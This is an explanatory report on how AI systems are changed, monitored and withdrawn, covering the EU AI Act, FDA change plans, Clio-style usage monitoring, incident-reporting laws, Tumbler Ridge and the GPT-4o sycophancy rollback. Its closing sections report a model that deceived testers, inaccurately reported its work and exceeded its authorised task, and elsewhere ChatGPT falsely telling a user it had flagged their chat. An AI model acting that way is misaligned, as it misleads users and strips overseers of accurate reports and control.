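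A high-risk system that has been substantially modified must go through a new conformity assessment. For systems that keep learning after release, the 2024 wording in the European Commission's *Article 43* exempts changes that the provider specified in advance. The EU has since amended the article. It has also postponed the high-risk rules to December 2027 and August 2028, the latest dates the Commission had proposed, according to William Fry's *EU Publishes Draft Guidelines on Classification of High-Risk AI Systems* (2026).

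None of this would have covered the insurer's brochure, because handling home insurance claims is not a high-risk use. For high-risk systems, even routine changes are difficult to classify. CERRE gives the example of a retailer that has bought a tool to rank job applicants. It asks whether the retailer's HR department makes a substantial modification by retraining the tool on the latest twelve months of applications, and whether the vendor makes one by replacing the general-purpose model inside it. The answer depends largely on which changes the first assessment anticipated, which gives providers a reason to write that assessment broadly. General-purpose systems usually have no such assessment, so there is nothing to compare a change with. As of June 2026, the Commission had not yet published its guidance on these questions.

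For general-purpose models, the Commission uses a different measure. Under its 2025 guidelines, summarised in the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a company that modifies somebody else's model becomes a provider only if the modification takes more than a third of the computation used to train the original. If the company cannot know or estimate the original's training computation, the threshold is a third of $10^{23}$ arithmetic operations, or a third of $10^{25}$ for models with systemic risk, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*. A company that becomes a provider this way has duties only for its modification. The guidelines are not binding, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

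This threshold determines who has to document a model, but it is a poor guide to how much the model's behaviour has changed. A new system prompt involves no training, so it can never reach the threshold. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) adds that the threshold does not apply to the original provider, whose later training counts as part of the same model's life under the Act. The original provider must still keep its documentation up to date.

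### Approving changes in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets makers of medical devices that use AI submit a plan for future changes for approval along with the device itself. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) states that the plan should describe the intended changes, explain how the manufacturer will develop, test and introduce them, and assess their likely effects. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make these changes without a new application for each. Changes outside the plan may still need a new application.

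The insurer could adopt the same idea without a regulator. Its plan might let the marketing team add documents at any time, provided that the assistant first answers 1,000 questions about payment without promising any, and that someone can remove the document within an hour. A brochure that led to false promises in more than a quarter of replies to the hotel question would almost certainly have failed that test, so the plan would have prevented harm that the change record only helped to explain afterwards.

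Planning of this kind works best if the organisation controls the change and knows what it might break. CERRE imagines a hospital where one system rates patients' risk before surgery and another uses the rating to decide how readily to raise an alarm afterwards. The maker of the first system recalibrates it under an approved plan, and its accuracy improves. But the ratings now mean something slightly different, so the second system may give worse warnings although nobody has changed it. The hospital would then have a new risk even if both makers had followed their own plans correctly.

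The maker of a medical device built on another company's language model cannot plan changes that the model's provider will decide on. In August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper on devices that use generative AI. Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input For Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026) explains that the FDA recognises such devices can change through their prompts, retrieval, guardrails and interfaces as well as the model. The FDA is considering whether to accept more uncertainty before approval in return for closer monitoring afterwards. That monitoring might have to include the underlying model, according to the National Law Review's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026).

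The paper sets no rules, and MedTech Dive reports that no medical device on the market yet uses generative AI in a regulated way. Advance approval therefore has little track record with language models. CERRE also suggests checking periodically whether many small changes add up to a substantial one. This safeguard would suit language models, though CERRE notes that it would add to providers' compliance work.

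### Costs and objections

The insurer could trace its false promise because it had kept the customer's conversation. Keeping conversations longer lets it trace more problems, but they may mention illnesses, debts and family quarrels, so a leak would do more harm. The insurer can instead store the version identifiers for each reply for years and delete the conversations after, say, three months. If a complaint arrives later, the customer may have her own copy, or employees can put similar questions to the version that answered her. These tests are weaker evidence about her conversation but still useful evidence about the version. Deleting conversations this early would not work for harms that build up over a year, because an investigator would need the conversations that people most want deleted.

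Providers can also object that system prompts and filter rules are trade secrets, and that publishing the rules would help people get round them. These are good reasons to withhold the contents of a change, but not its date. A provider could announce that it changed a filter on 3 June without revealing the new threshold. It could also publish a hash of each system prompt, so that a court could check that the prompt it receives is the one in use at the time. CERRE notes that the AI Act leaves unsettled how trade secrets fit with a seller's duty to help a customer that turns its system into a high-risk one.

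A stronger objection is that these requirements could slow updates. Providers change their systems constantly, and a security fix should not wait for a committee. CERRE warns that a broad reading of "substantial modification" could discourage companies from improving their products for fear of a new assessment. (Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft are among the members that gave support or input to the series, though CERRE makes the author alone responsible for the conclusions.) This objection applies much more to repeating an assessment than to keeping a record, because release software can write most of an entry automatically and someone can review an urgent fix the next day. Together AI's precision labels and Replicate's hashes suggest that disclosure need not be burdensome either, although hosts of published models have less to keep secret than developers of closed ones.

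Even good disclosure is of limited use if outsiders are not allowed to test it. Abraham and Bucknall found that six of the nine companies had terms that restrict or could restrict benchmarking. Only Cohere's terms prohibit it explicitly. The other five contain broader restrictions on competing products, which the companies might or might not apply to independent researchers. There is some reason to worry that they would, since Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to Claude in July 2025 under such a clause, and press reports listed benchmarking among Anthropic's concerns. But OpenAI is a direct competitor, so the case is weak evidence of how Anthropic would treat a university.

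Abraham and Bucknall propose a legal safe harbour for benchmarking done in good faith for governance, auditing or academic research. To qualify, researchers might have to publish their methods, have no commercial aim and notify the provider. An insurer that tests its own assistant has a commercial aim, so it might not qualify. The insurer would be wise to get permission for its regression tests written into the contract, since rerunning 2,000 requests after every update could count as benchmarking.

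## Finding harms that nobody listed in advance

The insurer discovered the false promises because a customer complained, and it knew what to search for because such promises were already on its list of forbidden replies. No regression test covers a harm that nobody has listed, and the people it affects may not connect it with the system, so somebody has to look for it in real use. NIST AI 800-4, published in March 2026, describes how far organisations have got with this. Rao and colleagues held three workshops for it in April and May 2025 and reviewed 87 papers. They report over 250 attendees, though their figures for the three workshops add up to 216. They sort monitoring into six categories and list the unsolved problems specific to each.

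| Category | Question | Problems listed |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Does the system still work as intended? | 5 |
| Operations | Is the service consistent across its infrastructure? | 2 |
| Human factors | Is the system transparent to people, and is its output good? | 6 |
| Security | Can people attack or misuse it? | 1 |
| Compliance | Does it follow laws and rules? | 2 |
| Large-scale impacts | Does it promote human flourishing? | 3 |

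Human factors has the longest list of problems, but only by one. The security list is short partly because Rao and colleagues put problems with reporting flaws and incidents on a separate list that applies to every category. The mix of comments is better evidence than the length of the lists. Human factors made up a larger share of workshop participants' comments than of the papers' content, and the reverse was true of security. People who run these systems may be meeting a problem that researchers have written less about, although a few hundred workshop participants are not a representative sample.

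One of the six problems is a lack of research on feedback loops between people and AI. Participants asked how to document the ways that using a system changes people's behaviour, how to monitor sycophancy, and how to learn whether users are children or doctors without identifying them. Noticing the case of the woman and her dozen quarrels with her sister would require answers to these questions.

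Participants also mentioned the "streetlight effect", the tendency to search where data are easy to get. OpenAI had this problem when some ChatGPT users began to lose touch with reality. According to Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, the company's investigators were looking for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, but not yet for signs of self-harm or psychological distress.

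Searching for a harm listed in advance can produce many reports. OpenAI made 126,597 reports to the US clearinghouse for child exploitation in the first half of 2026, according to its *Trust & transparency* page. US law requires companies to report child exploitation material, and software can recognise known images. OpenAI's investigators had no comparable duty to report distress and no ready-made tool to detect it.

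### Grouping conversations by what they have in common

A provider cannot read hundreds of millions of conversations, and most users would object if it tried. Anthropic built a tool for this problem, which it introduced in 2024 as Clio and has since renamed Anthropic Insights. It works in four steps, which Alex Tamkin and colleagues at Anthropic described when they introduced it:

1. A researcher writes a question, and Claude answers it for every conversation in the sample. Anthropic (2026) gives the example "What type of guidance is this person asking for?" The answers are short and should leave out names and other private details.
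2. Software converts each answer into a list of numbers, so that answers with similar meanings have similar numbers, and then divides them into groups.
3. Claude reads examples from each group, writes a title and a summary, and arranges the groups under broader headings.
4. The tool withholds groups that contain too few people or conversations, and Claude checks the remaining summaries for anything that could identify someone. The researcher sees only the surviving categories and the share of conversations in each.

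Suppose the home insurer uses a similar tool to group a month's 50,000 conversations by what each customer was trying to achieve. Most groups match the approved tasks, but one group of 140 conversations is titled "finding wording that will get damage covered". These customers describe a slow leak, learn that the policy covers only sudden ones, and ask how to phrase the report. Nobody at the insurer had expected the assistant to coach claimants, so no test covers it. The assistant may be helping some of these customers commit fraud and helping others describe honestly what happened. The summary alone doesn't show which, so employees have to read some of the conversations.

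A classifier, by contrast, is a program that compares each conversation with a fixed description, such as "the customer asks how to word a claim", and flags the matches. It can count cases and trigger action on a single conversation, but someone has to write the description first. Grouping needs no description, but it cannot help an individual because the tool deliberately hides individuals. It would make sense for the insurer to use grouping to discover the coaching, then build a classifier to count cases of it.

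Anthropic reported early on that Clio had found misuse its classifiers missed, including a network of automated accounts that used Claude to write spam for search engines. No single conversation broke the rules, but the pattern across accounts did. Anthropic's classifiers also sometimes missed harmful content when a user asked for a translation, and Clio found some of these conversations. Grouping works well in both cases because they involve many similar conversations.

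The researcher's question still limits what the tool can find. Suppose a man believes he has made a breakthrough in physics because Claude keeps confirming it. If the question is about the subject of each conversation, the tool will group him with people asking for help with physics. He would stand out only if the researcher had thought to ask, for example, how the user's beliefs changed during the conversation.

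Withholding small groups also hides rare harms. If the tool drops every group of fewer than 200 conversations, a sample of 250,000 would be too small to reveal severe reality distortion. At the rate Anthropic measured in December 2025, it would appear in about 192 conversations, which would be dropped even if they were all in one group. A lower limit would reveal more but make it easier to work out who the users were. A sample ten times as large would solve this case at about ten times the cost, but a harm ten times as rare would still be hidden.

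### Letting outsiders ask the questions

In spring 2026 Anthropic let three outside groups run their own studies with the tool: the Social and Language Technologies Lab at Stanford, the Human Information Processing Lab at Oxford, and METR, a non-profit that evaluates the most advanced AI models. Each group wrote its own questions and analysed roughly 250,000 conversations from April and May. Anthropic believes that no AI company had previously let outsiders run public, independent studies of its usage data.

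Stanford's results are the most relevant to unlisted harms. Earlier research suggested that people mostly give AI tasks with little at stake. Stanford found that in over half of the conversations, people delegated work that affects others or is hard to undo, most often when they wanted professional guidance on legal or financial questions. Anyone who based a monitoring plan on the earlier research would have looked in the wrong places. However, people set the direction in nearly three quarters of conversations and usually adapted what Claude wrote instead of using it word for word.

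The Oxford group found that users tended to be more positive in conversations where Claude was warmer, and to push back in those where it refused. Claude's behavior could have influenced the users' behavior, or the reverse. METR compared how long coding tasks took with Claude's estimates of how long they would have taken without AI. Its early results suggest that newer models save more time. Neither group had finished its write-up when Anthropic described the pilot.

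The researchers had considerable independence. They can publish results that embarrass Anthropic, which could review their work only for user privacy, confidential information, accuracy and anything that might help people break its rules. Anthropic still chose the partners and could have used the accuracy review to object to unwelcome conclusions, though nothing suggests that it did. In each study, it altered or removed fewer than 5% of categories, mostly those describing how users had got round safeguards, and told the researchers which ones and why. Imperial College London audited the privacy of the data.

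A more serious weakness is that nobody could check the answers against the conversations. A badly worded question can sort conversations into misleading categories. Anthropic's staff revise questions many times over several weeks to avoid this, but the outside groups could not do the same because each revision would have needed another privacy review. They tested their questions on WildChat first, but some that worked well on its more casual conversations produced misleading categories on Claude traffic. Anthropic responded with guidance on interpreting the results, and it is looking for better ways to develop questions in advance.

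The pilot was also slow and expensive by the standards of an AI company, so Anthropic has not decided how far to expand it. Until it does, outsiders can study the categories Anthropic has released but cannot use the underlying data to answer new questions.

### What reports and databases miss

Some harms, such as the student's lost skill, leave no trace in the conversation, so providers also need people to tell them what happened.

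Users are unreliable reporters of harm. Participants in the NIST workshops expected people to ignore pop-up surveys unless they were unhappy. According to other research cited by Rao and colleagues, people may not report a harm if reporting is a burden or they do not know they can. Users with false beliefs have little reason to complain, as the Claude ratings suggested, and may wrongly think that the company already knows. ChatGPT repeatedly and falsely told Allan Brooks, a Canadian who spent weeks in a delusional exchange with it, that it had flagged their conversation to OpenAI. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, discovered this by reading the whole exchange (Fortune, 2025). A provider could search replies for such claims and add a link to a real reporting form.

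Users describe effects to support staff in their own words, but staff often hear about only one case at a time. If three customers ring the insurer in a month to say that the assistant "told me what to write", three employees may each treat the call as an oddity. The insurer could group its support calls in the same way as its conversations, but it would also need somebody to act on the result. Participants in the NIST workshops found it unclear what organisations plan to do when they detect an anomaly.

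Incident databases collect cases from many companies. Among the best known are a monitor run by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a tracker at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and the AI Incident Database. Each uses its own criteria, so their counts are hard to combine. Workshop participants also complained that incident monitoring depends heavily on news coverage. Newspapers report deaths and lawsuits, so the databases contain few cases of gradual harm, such as people who slowly stop calling their friends.

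Harm spread thinly over many people may not produce any incidents. If a chatbot led each of a million people to skip one conversation with a friend every month, nobody would complain, and no individual's log would look unusual. A provider could find the effect only by comparing groups, for example by surveying users who had randomly received different versions, and it would have to think to ask about friendship.

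Providers cannot see some uses, such as when people run a model with published weights on their own machines. A model's developer may also have to rely on business customers to monitor how their staff use it and pass the information on.

Outside researchers can look for harms that a company has overlooked, but they usually don't have its logs. They rely instead on invented users or on transcripts from people who mostly know already that something went wrong.

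### Tumbler Ridge: a flag that stopped short of the police

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes how the company decides what to do about potentially dangerous conversations. Automated systems flag a conversation or account. Trained staff then read it in context and decide whether to dismiss it, ban the user or pass it on for closer investigation. Investigators assess the risk against structured criteria, and OpenAI notifies the police if it sees an imminent and credible risk of harm to others.

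In June 2025 this system flagged an 18-year-old in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, who had described scenes of gun violence to ChatGPT over several days. About a dozen employees debated what to do, according to The Wall Street Journal's *OpenAI Employees Raised Alarms About Canada Shooting Suspect Months Ago* (2026). Some saw the messages as a sign of real violence and urged the company's leaders to tell the Canadian police. The leaders decided that the case did not meet the threshold for doing so, and OpenAI only banned the account. On 10 February 2026 the 18-year-old killed eight people, including her mother, her half-brother and five pupils at a school, and then herself.

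OpenAI had listed this harm, its software detected it, and people read the conversations, but the case did not meet the company's threshold for telling the police. Banning the user also failed to keep her off ChatGPT. OpenAI discovered her second account only after her name became public, according to a letter that O'Leary (2026), its vice president of global policy, wrote to Canada's AI minister on 26 February.

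A high threshold for contacting the police has a reasonable purpose. Suppose reviewers read 10,000 accounts that describe violence, and ten of the users will attack someone. If the reviewers recognise eight of the ten and wrongly suspect 2% of the rest, they will send the police to eight future attackers and about 200 harmless people, including teenagers writing horror stories. OpenAI told the Journal that it weighs the risk of violence against privacy and the distress that unnecessary police involvement can cause.

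It is also unclear whether a referral would have prevented the attack. The Straits Times' *OpenAI's ban of Canada school shooter's account raises scrutiny* reports that the police already knew about the woman's mental health problems, and had removed guns from her home and later returned them. A warning about planned shootings might have changed their view of the guns.

O'Leary wrote in the letter that OpenAI had begun to change its criteria some months earlier. A user no longer has to mention a target, a means and a time before the company contacts the police, and mental health and behavioural experts help with difficult cases. Under the new criteria, OpenAI would have referred the account. The company also promised a direct contact for the Canadian police, better detection of banned users who return, and periodic checks of the thresholds in its automated systems. Sam Altman, its chief executive,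 apologised to the town in an April letter quoted in Fortune (2026).

The minister understood that OpenAI would also apply the new criteria to cases it had flagged in the past. BetaKit's *OpenAI sets new safety standards following Solomon meeting* notes that the company did not specifically confirm this. The review would be worth doing even if every old case was harmless, because it would show how many more people the new criteria flag.

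Who decided not to alert the police is in dispute. On 2 September 2026, people present at the shooting filed 30 complaints against OpenAI and Altman in San Francisco. They allege that the company's investigators recommended alerting the police and that its public relations department overruled them, according to *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026). Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, calls this false and denies that public relations played any part. British Columbia has also sued and accuses the company of failing to warn the police, according to *OpenAI Knew of Alarming Chats Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting* (Tech Times UK, 2026).

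The disagreement inside the company went beyond one case. Mint's *OpenAI ignored employee pleas to report a violent ChatGPT user*, summarising a later Wall Street Journal investigation, describes a meeting in summer 2025 at which staff went through about ten cases to settle the criteria for contacting the police. Investigators wanted to do so far more often than the usual 15 to 30 times a year, while the legal team argued for more privacy. They discussed a Texas teenager who uploaded a map of his school and photographs of himself with a gun. ChatGPT had spent hours joining in his fantasies of a shooting. OpenAI did not report him, and employees know of no violence by him since.

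OpenAI now contacts the police much more often. Rijo (2026) reports in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* that the company made over 200 referrals between July and September 2026. That is about 800 a year, or 27 to 53 times the earlier rate if both figures count the same thing. ChatGPT's audience has less than doubled since mid-2025, so audience growth explains little of the rise. Rijo notes that OpenAI gave no earlier figure for comparison and did not say how many referrals led to arrests.

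Without data on outcomes, outsiders can't tell whether 200 referrals is too many or too few. OpenAI says the referrals are helping to disrupt violent plans, and cites a report on a Brazilian farmer whom police accused of using ChatGPT to discuss plans to kill his eight-year-old son. He spent 54 days in custody and denies guilt. His lawyer objects that OpenAI gave investigators his messages but not ChatGPT's replies. If the lawyer is right, investigators could not see whether ChatGPT had discouraged him or played along, as it did with the teenager in Texas.

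Canadian critics disagree about the remedy. Michael Geist, a law professor, favours openness about how companies handle such cases over a duty to report them, as the title of his article, *More Transparency Not Police Reporting* (Geist, 2026), indicates. Cynthia Khoo, a technology and human rights lawyer, told the Straits Times that AI companies might become a private surveillance arm of the police. Tracy Vaillancourt, who studies violence prevention, called the decision not to refer the account "a missed opportunity". More openness would help with both worries, since figures on referrals and their outcomes would show whether companies refer too many accounts or too few.

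### ChatGPT for Teens: alerts that did not arrive

OpenAI announced ChatGPT for Teens in August 2026 with stronger protections for users under 18. Parents who link their account to their child's can choose to receive alerts about high-risk behaviour. An automated system and a human reviewer check each alert before it is sent, and parents cannot read the conversation.

Common Sense Media, a non-profit that reviews technology for families, tested whether ChatGPT's alerts reached parents. According to the Los Angeles Times' *ChatGPT’s teen safeguards failed to alert parents during suicide conversations, report finds*, the non-profit's researchers posed as teenagers and tried more than 4,000 prompts before and after the launch. On more than a dozen new accounts, they also discussed suicide, self-harm or eating disorders for up to an hour. Only a handful of alerts reached the parent accounts.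 CNA's *OpenAI to limit weapons information for teens on ChatGPT in violence-prevention push* reports that some alerts came late.

Clinicians who read the replies judged much of the crisis advice sound, but many conversations that should have led to a referral to professional help did not. ChatGPT refused sexual role play, but some other protections were easy to switch off, and some got worse with the launch. Common Sense Media rated the product an "Unacceptable Risk" in October 2026 and urged OpenAI to stop marketing it to minors until it was safer.

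OpenAI objected that most of the testing may have taken place before the parental controls on the new accounts were fully active. If so, the missing alerts are weak evidence about how the controls work for a family that linked its accounts months ago. They would still matter to a parent who set up the controls because she was worried about her child that same day.

The small number of accounts is less of a problem than it seems, because a system that alerted parents nine times out of ten would almost never produce five alerts or fewer in a test with 15 accounts. The timing matters more, and OpenAI could settle that question from its records, which should show when the controls on each test account became active, when the software flagged the conversation and when a reviewer read it. These times would also show where the alerts got stuck, which the testers could not see from the parents' side.

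The testers have some stake in the results. Common Sense Media sponsored a California law on the same subject, and its Youth AI Safety Institute, which ran the tests, takes some money from industry, including the OpenAI Foundation. OpenAI also reviewed a draft for factual accuracy, although the institute says the company had no say over the findings. The funding would seem to give the institute little reason to be harsh on OpenAI, but sponsoring the law gives Common Sense Media some reason to find that companies need it.

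CNA lists further measures that OpenAI announced on 30 October. ChatGPT will be able to end chats in which a user seems fixated on violence, and the company may pause the account after several such chats. If the account belongs to a teenager, OpenAI plans to tell the parents. A paused account is easy for a parent to notice, but the plan still depends on parents receiving the alerts.

### Which incidents the law requires companies to report

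OpenAI did not refer the Tumbler Ridge account because its own criteria did not require it. Several laws now require AI companies to report incidents to the authorities, mostly after harm has occurred.

| Rule | Who reports | What they report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems | Death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, breaches of fundamental rights law, serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure or widespread breaches |
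| EU Code of Practice | Companies that signed it and offer the most capable general-purpose models | Similar incidents in which the model played a part, and serious cybersecurity breaches | 15 days; 10 for a death; 5 for cybersecurity; 2 for critical infrastructure |
| California's SB 53 | Developers of the most advanced models | "Critical safety incidents" | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury |
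| New York's RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | Large developers of such models | "Critical safety incidents" | 72 hours |

Article 55 of the AI Act requires providers of the most capable models to report serious incidents "without undue delay". Companies can show that they meet this article by following the Code of Practice, which is voluntary. Unresolved incidents also need updates at least every four weeks. Article 73 will matter little until the postponed rules on high-risk systems apply, and even then most chatbots will not count as high-risk.

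The European rules cover a single death if the provider establishes or reasonably suspects that its model helped to cause it. This condition matters a great deal for suicides, because a provider may never suspect its model if it has not read the user's conversations, and even if it has, it can argue that the user would have died anyway.

The American rules target catastrophes. California defines a critical safety incident roughly as injury or death after someone steals or tampers with a model's weights, injury or death after a developer loses control of a model, harm from a catastrophic risk, or a model deceiving its developer in a way that makes catastrophe more likely. A catastrophic risk involves more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over a billion dollars in damage, from a single incident. At Tumbler Ridge, eight people died and at least 25 were injured, but nobody had stolen the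 model or lost control of it, so the law would not have required a report even if the attack had happened in California. New York's definition is close to California's.

A company can comply with SB 53 without reporting any suicide, delusion or case of dependence among its users. California's Office of Emergency Services must also take reports from the public, but only about critical safety incidents.

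Laws on chatbots fill part of this gap. California's SB 243, as passed in 2025, requires operators of companion chatbots to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts. From July 2027 they must also report each year how often they referred users to crisis services. That number will be hard to interpret, because it rises if more users are in distress and also if the software gets better at detecting distress.

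California's governor signed Adam's Law, named after Adam Raine, in September 2026. It takes effect in July 2027 and covers crisis referrals, alerts to parents and checks on users' ages. OpenAI endorsed it. Common Sense Media reported that ChatGPT failed its tests in all three areas nine months before the law takes effect. The law's duties apply before anybody is hurt and protect individual users, which SB 53 does not do. But they concern harms that legislators already know about, so a company could meet all of them without looking for others.

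All these reporting duties, except SB 243's annual count, start with an incident that has a date, so they suit a single event such as a shooting better than a slow harm such as a year of growing dependence. EU rules on medicines address slow harms by having manufacturers regularly send regulators a safety report on each product. These reports cover suspected side effects, including those not proven to be caused by the medicine. The nearest equivalent for chatbots is voluntary. OpenAI has promised a Community Safety Report every six months, starting in early 2027, on violence and "other community safety issues". Rijo notes that the company has not said which figures the report will contain, so it can decide which findings to publish.

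## Internal reviews that release, block or withdraw a model

OpenAI's staff had read the Tumbler Ridge user's messages months before the attack, but only the company's leaders could decide to tell the police. Similarly, testers and monitoring teams report what they have found about a model, and someone then has to decide whether to release it, leave it running or withdraw it.

### Who decides, and on what evidence

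An organisation faces this decision before release, at each later change and after an incident. The table describes a reasonable arrangement for each.

| Review | Evidence | Who decides | Power to stop | Record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before release | Test results, testers' impressions, forecasts from replayed conversations | A senior manager, on the advice of a safety group | Postpone or cancel the release | Harms tested for, harms not tested for, objections, reasons for the decision |
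| At each change | Regression tests against the approved version | The team that runs the system if the change fits an agreed plan, otherwise the senior manager | Hold the change back, or limit it to a few users | An entry in the change record |
| After an incident | Affected conversations, complaints, the change record | One person on duty at first, then people who did not approve the release | Switch off a feature, restore the old version or withdraw the system | Dated steps, cause, people affected, what will change |

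A slow review before release delays the model, which costs the company money but hurts no users. A faulty model already in use, however, keeps running while people argue about it. After an incident, it therefore makes sense to let one person pause the system before any debate, even though that person will sometimes be wrong.

The review record has to include objections. If a manager releases a model despite a tester's doubts and the record contains only the decision, someone who later investigates a harm cannot tell whether anyone had raised it before release.

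In 2025, OpenAI had a formal procedure for its most dangerous models. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, an internal group of leaders called the Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leadership approves or rejects the recommendations, and a committee of the board oversees these decisions. The framework covers severe dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, while updates to ChatGPT's personality went through a looser process.

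### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) is an unusually frank account of a review that failed. In the year after launching GPT-4o in ChatGPT, OpenAI released five major updates to the model's personality and helpfulness. To make such an update, staff test many small training changes separately, combine them in one model and evaluate that model for launch.

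In the reinforcement learning part of training, the model writes replies, several reward signals score them, and high-scoring replies become more likely. The April update combined changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data, and one of them added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believed in its early assessment that together they had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

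In a hypothetical example, a frank reply scores 8 on the main signal and a flattering one scores 6, while on signals that reflect users' approval they score 5 and 9. The flattering reply scores higher overall once approval makes up more than a third of the total weight. If three changes each shift 12% of the total weight to approval, no single change is enough to put the flattering reply ahead, but all three together are.

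The reviewers had four kinds of evidence:

- **Automated tests** of mathematics, coding, chat and personality generally looked good.
- **A/B tests**, in which a small number of users tried the new model, suggested that they liked it.
- **Safety evaluations** could block a launch, but they mostly covered direct harm by malicious users. OpenAI also tracked invented facts and deception, mainly to follow overall progress.
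- **Expert testers** spent time talking to the model. Some said that it "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style, and none explicitly reported sycophancy.

OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy, although staff had discussed the risk in GPT-4o for a while. Its research on emotional reliance was under way but not yet part of the launch process. When good metrics conflicted with testers' unease, OpenAI launched the model because the users who had tried it seemed to like it. It later called this decision "the wrong call".

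The reversal took less than a week:

- **Thursday 24 April:** OpenAI began to release the update, and completed the release on Friday.
- **Sunday 27 April:** After two days of monitoring early use and feedback, staff concluded that the model was not behaving as they expected. Late that night they changed the system prompt to reduce the flattery.
- **Monday 28 April:** They began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours.
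- **Friday 2 May:** OpenAI published its detailed account.

OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter statement from earlier that week, blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and too little attention to how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. ChatGPT then had 500 million weekly users, so the update reached a very large audience even in a few days. The update flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

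Sycophancy was an unmeasured harm, because people at OpenAI had foreseen it but nobody had a launch test for it. The company's Model Spec discouraged it, and researchers at Anthropic had published tests for it in 2023. Those tests mostly check behavior such as whether a model abandons a correct answer when the user objects, so they might have missed the emotional side of sycophancy. But the change was obvious within days of release, so even a crude test would have had a fair chance of detecting it.

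The A/B test was misleading about this fault. Cheng and colleagues found that people tend to rate agreeable replies more highly, so a test that measures approval will tend to favour a flattering model. A larger test would only have increased confidence in the wrong result.

### How much a tester's unease should count

In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, the programmer Willison (2025) thought the biggest mistake was giving automated tests and A/B results priority over the human testers' judgment. Always giving the testers priority would cause problems too, since somebody probably dislikes the tone of every update.

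Suppose one update in 20 has a serious flaw, and testers feel uneasy about 80% of the flawed updates and 20% of the sound ones. Out of 100 updates, they would be uneasy about four flawed ones and 19 sound ones, so about one in six of the updates that made them uneasy would have a serious flaw. That is more than triple the original 5% risk. It is too low to justify cancelling an update, but high enough to justify holding it for a week while somebody works out what feels off and writes a test for it. OpenAI describes its choice as whether to withhold the update despite the good results, but a short delay might have been enough.

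### Which promises OpenAI kept

OpenAI promised to treat invented facts, deception, and problems with reliability or personality as possible reasons to block a launch, even if the evidence was indirect or qualitative and even if A/B tests looked good. It also promised to add sycophancy tests to its launch process, to let volunteers try some models early, and to announce subtle updates along with their known limitations, since there was "no such thing as a 'small' launch".

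OpenAI soon added the sycophancy test, and its August 2025 safety report on GPT-5 includes scores for it. However, the trial of forecasts from replayed conversations did not cover flattery. The promise to announce changes has also been of limited use to anyone trying to trace a harmful reply. Abraham and Bucknall found in 2026 that OpenAI still did not disclose which snapshot ChatGPT was running.

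The rollback removed less of the sycophancy than it seemed to. It restored an earlier version of GPT-4o, and OpenAI later reported that GPT-5 was much less sycophantic than GPT-4o. An incident review limited to undoing the latest change will not examine faults already present in the previous version.

Withdrawing GPT-4o altogether was much harder. OpenAI replaced it with GPT-5 in ChatGPT on 7 August 2025, but brought it back for paying customers within days after users protested, some of them saying they had lost a friend. The company removed it from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, after families had sued over deaths that they linked to it. OpenAI said that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day, though that was probably several hundred thousand people.

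The people who had used the model longest may have included many of those most at risk from it and those whom its sudden removal would upset most. Reviewers who withdraw a model therefore also have to plan for its users, for example by giving notice and telling them where to find help. OpenAI could skip this step in April 2025 because the update it withdrew was three days old and users had not had time to grow attached to it.

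### GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it would not release its newest model (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). The company had planned to launch the model, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026), citing the Wall Street Journal, describes the model as more deceptive than its predecessor. In some tests the model did not accurately disclose what it had done, and it tended to go beyond its authorised task without checking back.

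OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, described a trade-off in making models more persistent. According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*, the model had improved on "model laziness", in which an AI stops before finishing a task. A model that pushes through obstacles is more useful, but some obstacles, such as a missing permission, are there for a reason. OpenAI plans to find out what caused the regression and to keep refining the underlying model.

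This is good evidence that a model's behaviour can now block its launch. The announcement came at a bad time for OpenAI, the day before its annual developer conference. But the decision does not show that the company now listens to uneasy testers when evaluation results look good, because this model's results were bad. Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* reports that the model did worse than the previous version on two safety evaluations, which Jain's interview with the Journal did not name.

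OpenAI's next release, GPT-6.2 Astra in November, makes it hard to tell what standard a model must meet. According to its safety document, as quoted by thezvi, GPT-6.2 Astra performed similarly to GPT-6 Astra on most alignment evaluations but was more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting its work. Honest reporting was one of the two areas in which GPT-6.1 had fallen short. GPT-6.2 may have been much better than GPT-6.1 and only slightly worse than GPT-6, which would make the two decisions consistent. Outsiders cannot check this without knowing which evaluations counted and what score a model needed to pass.

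### Reviews that begin in training

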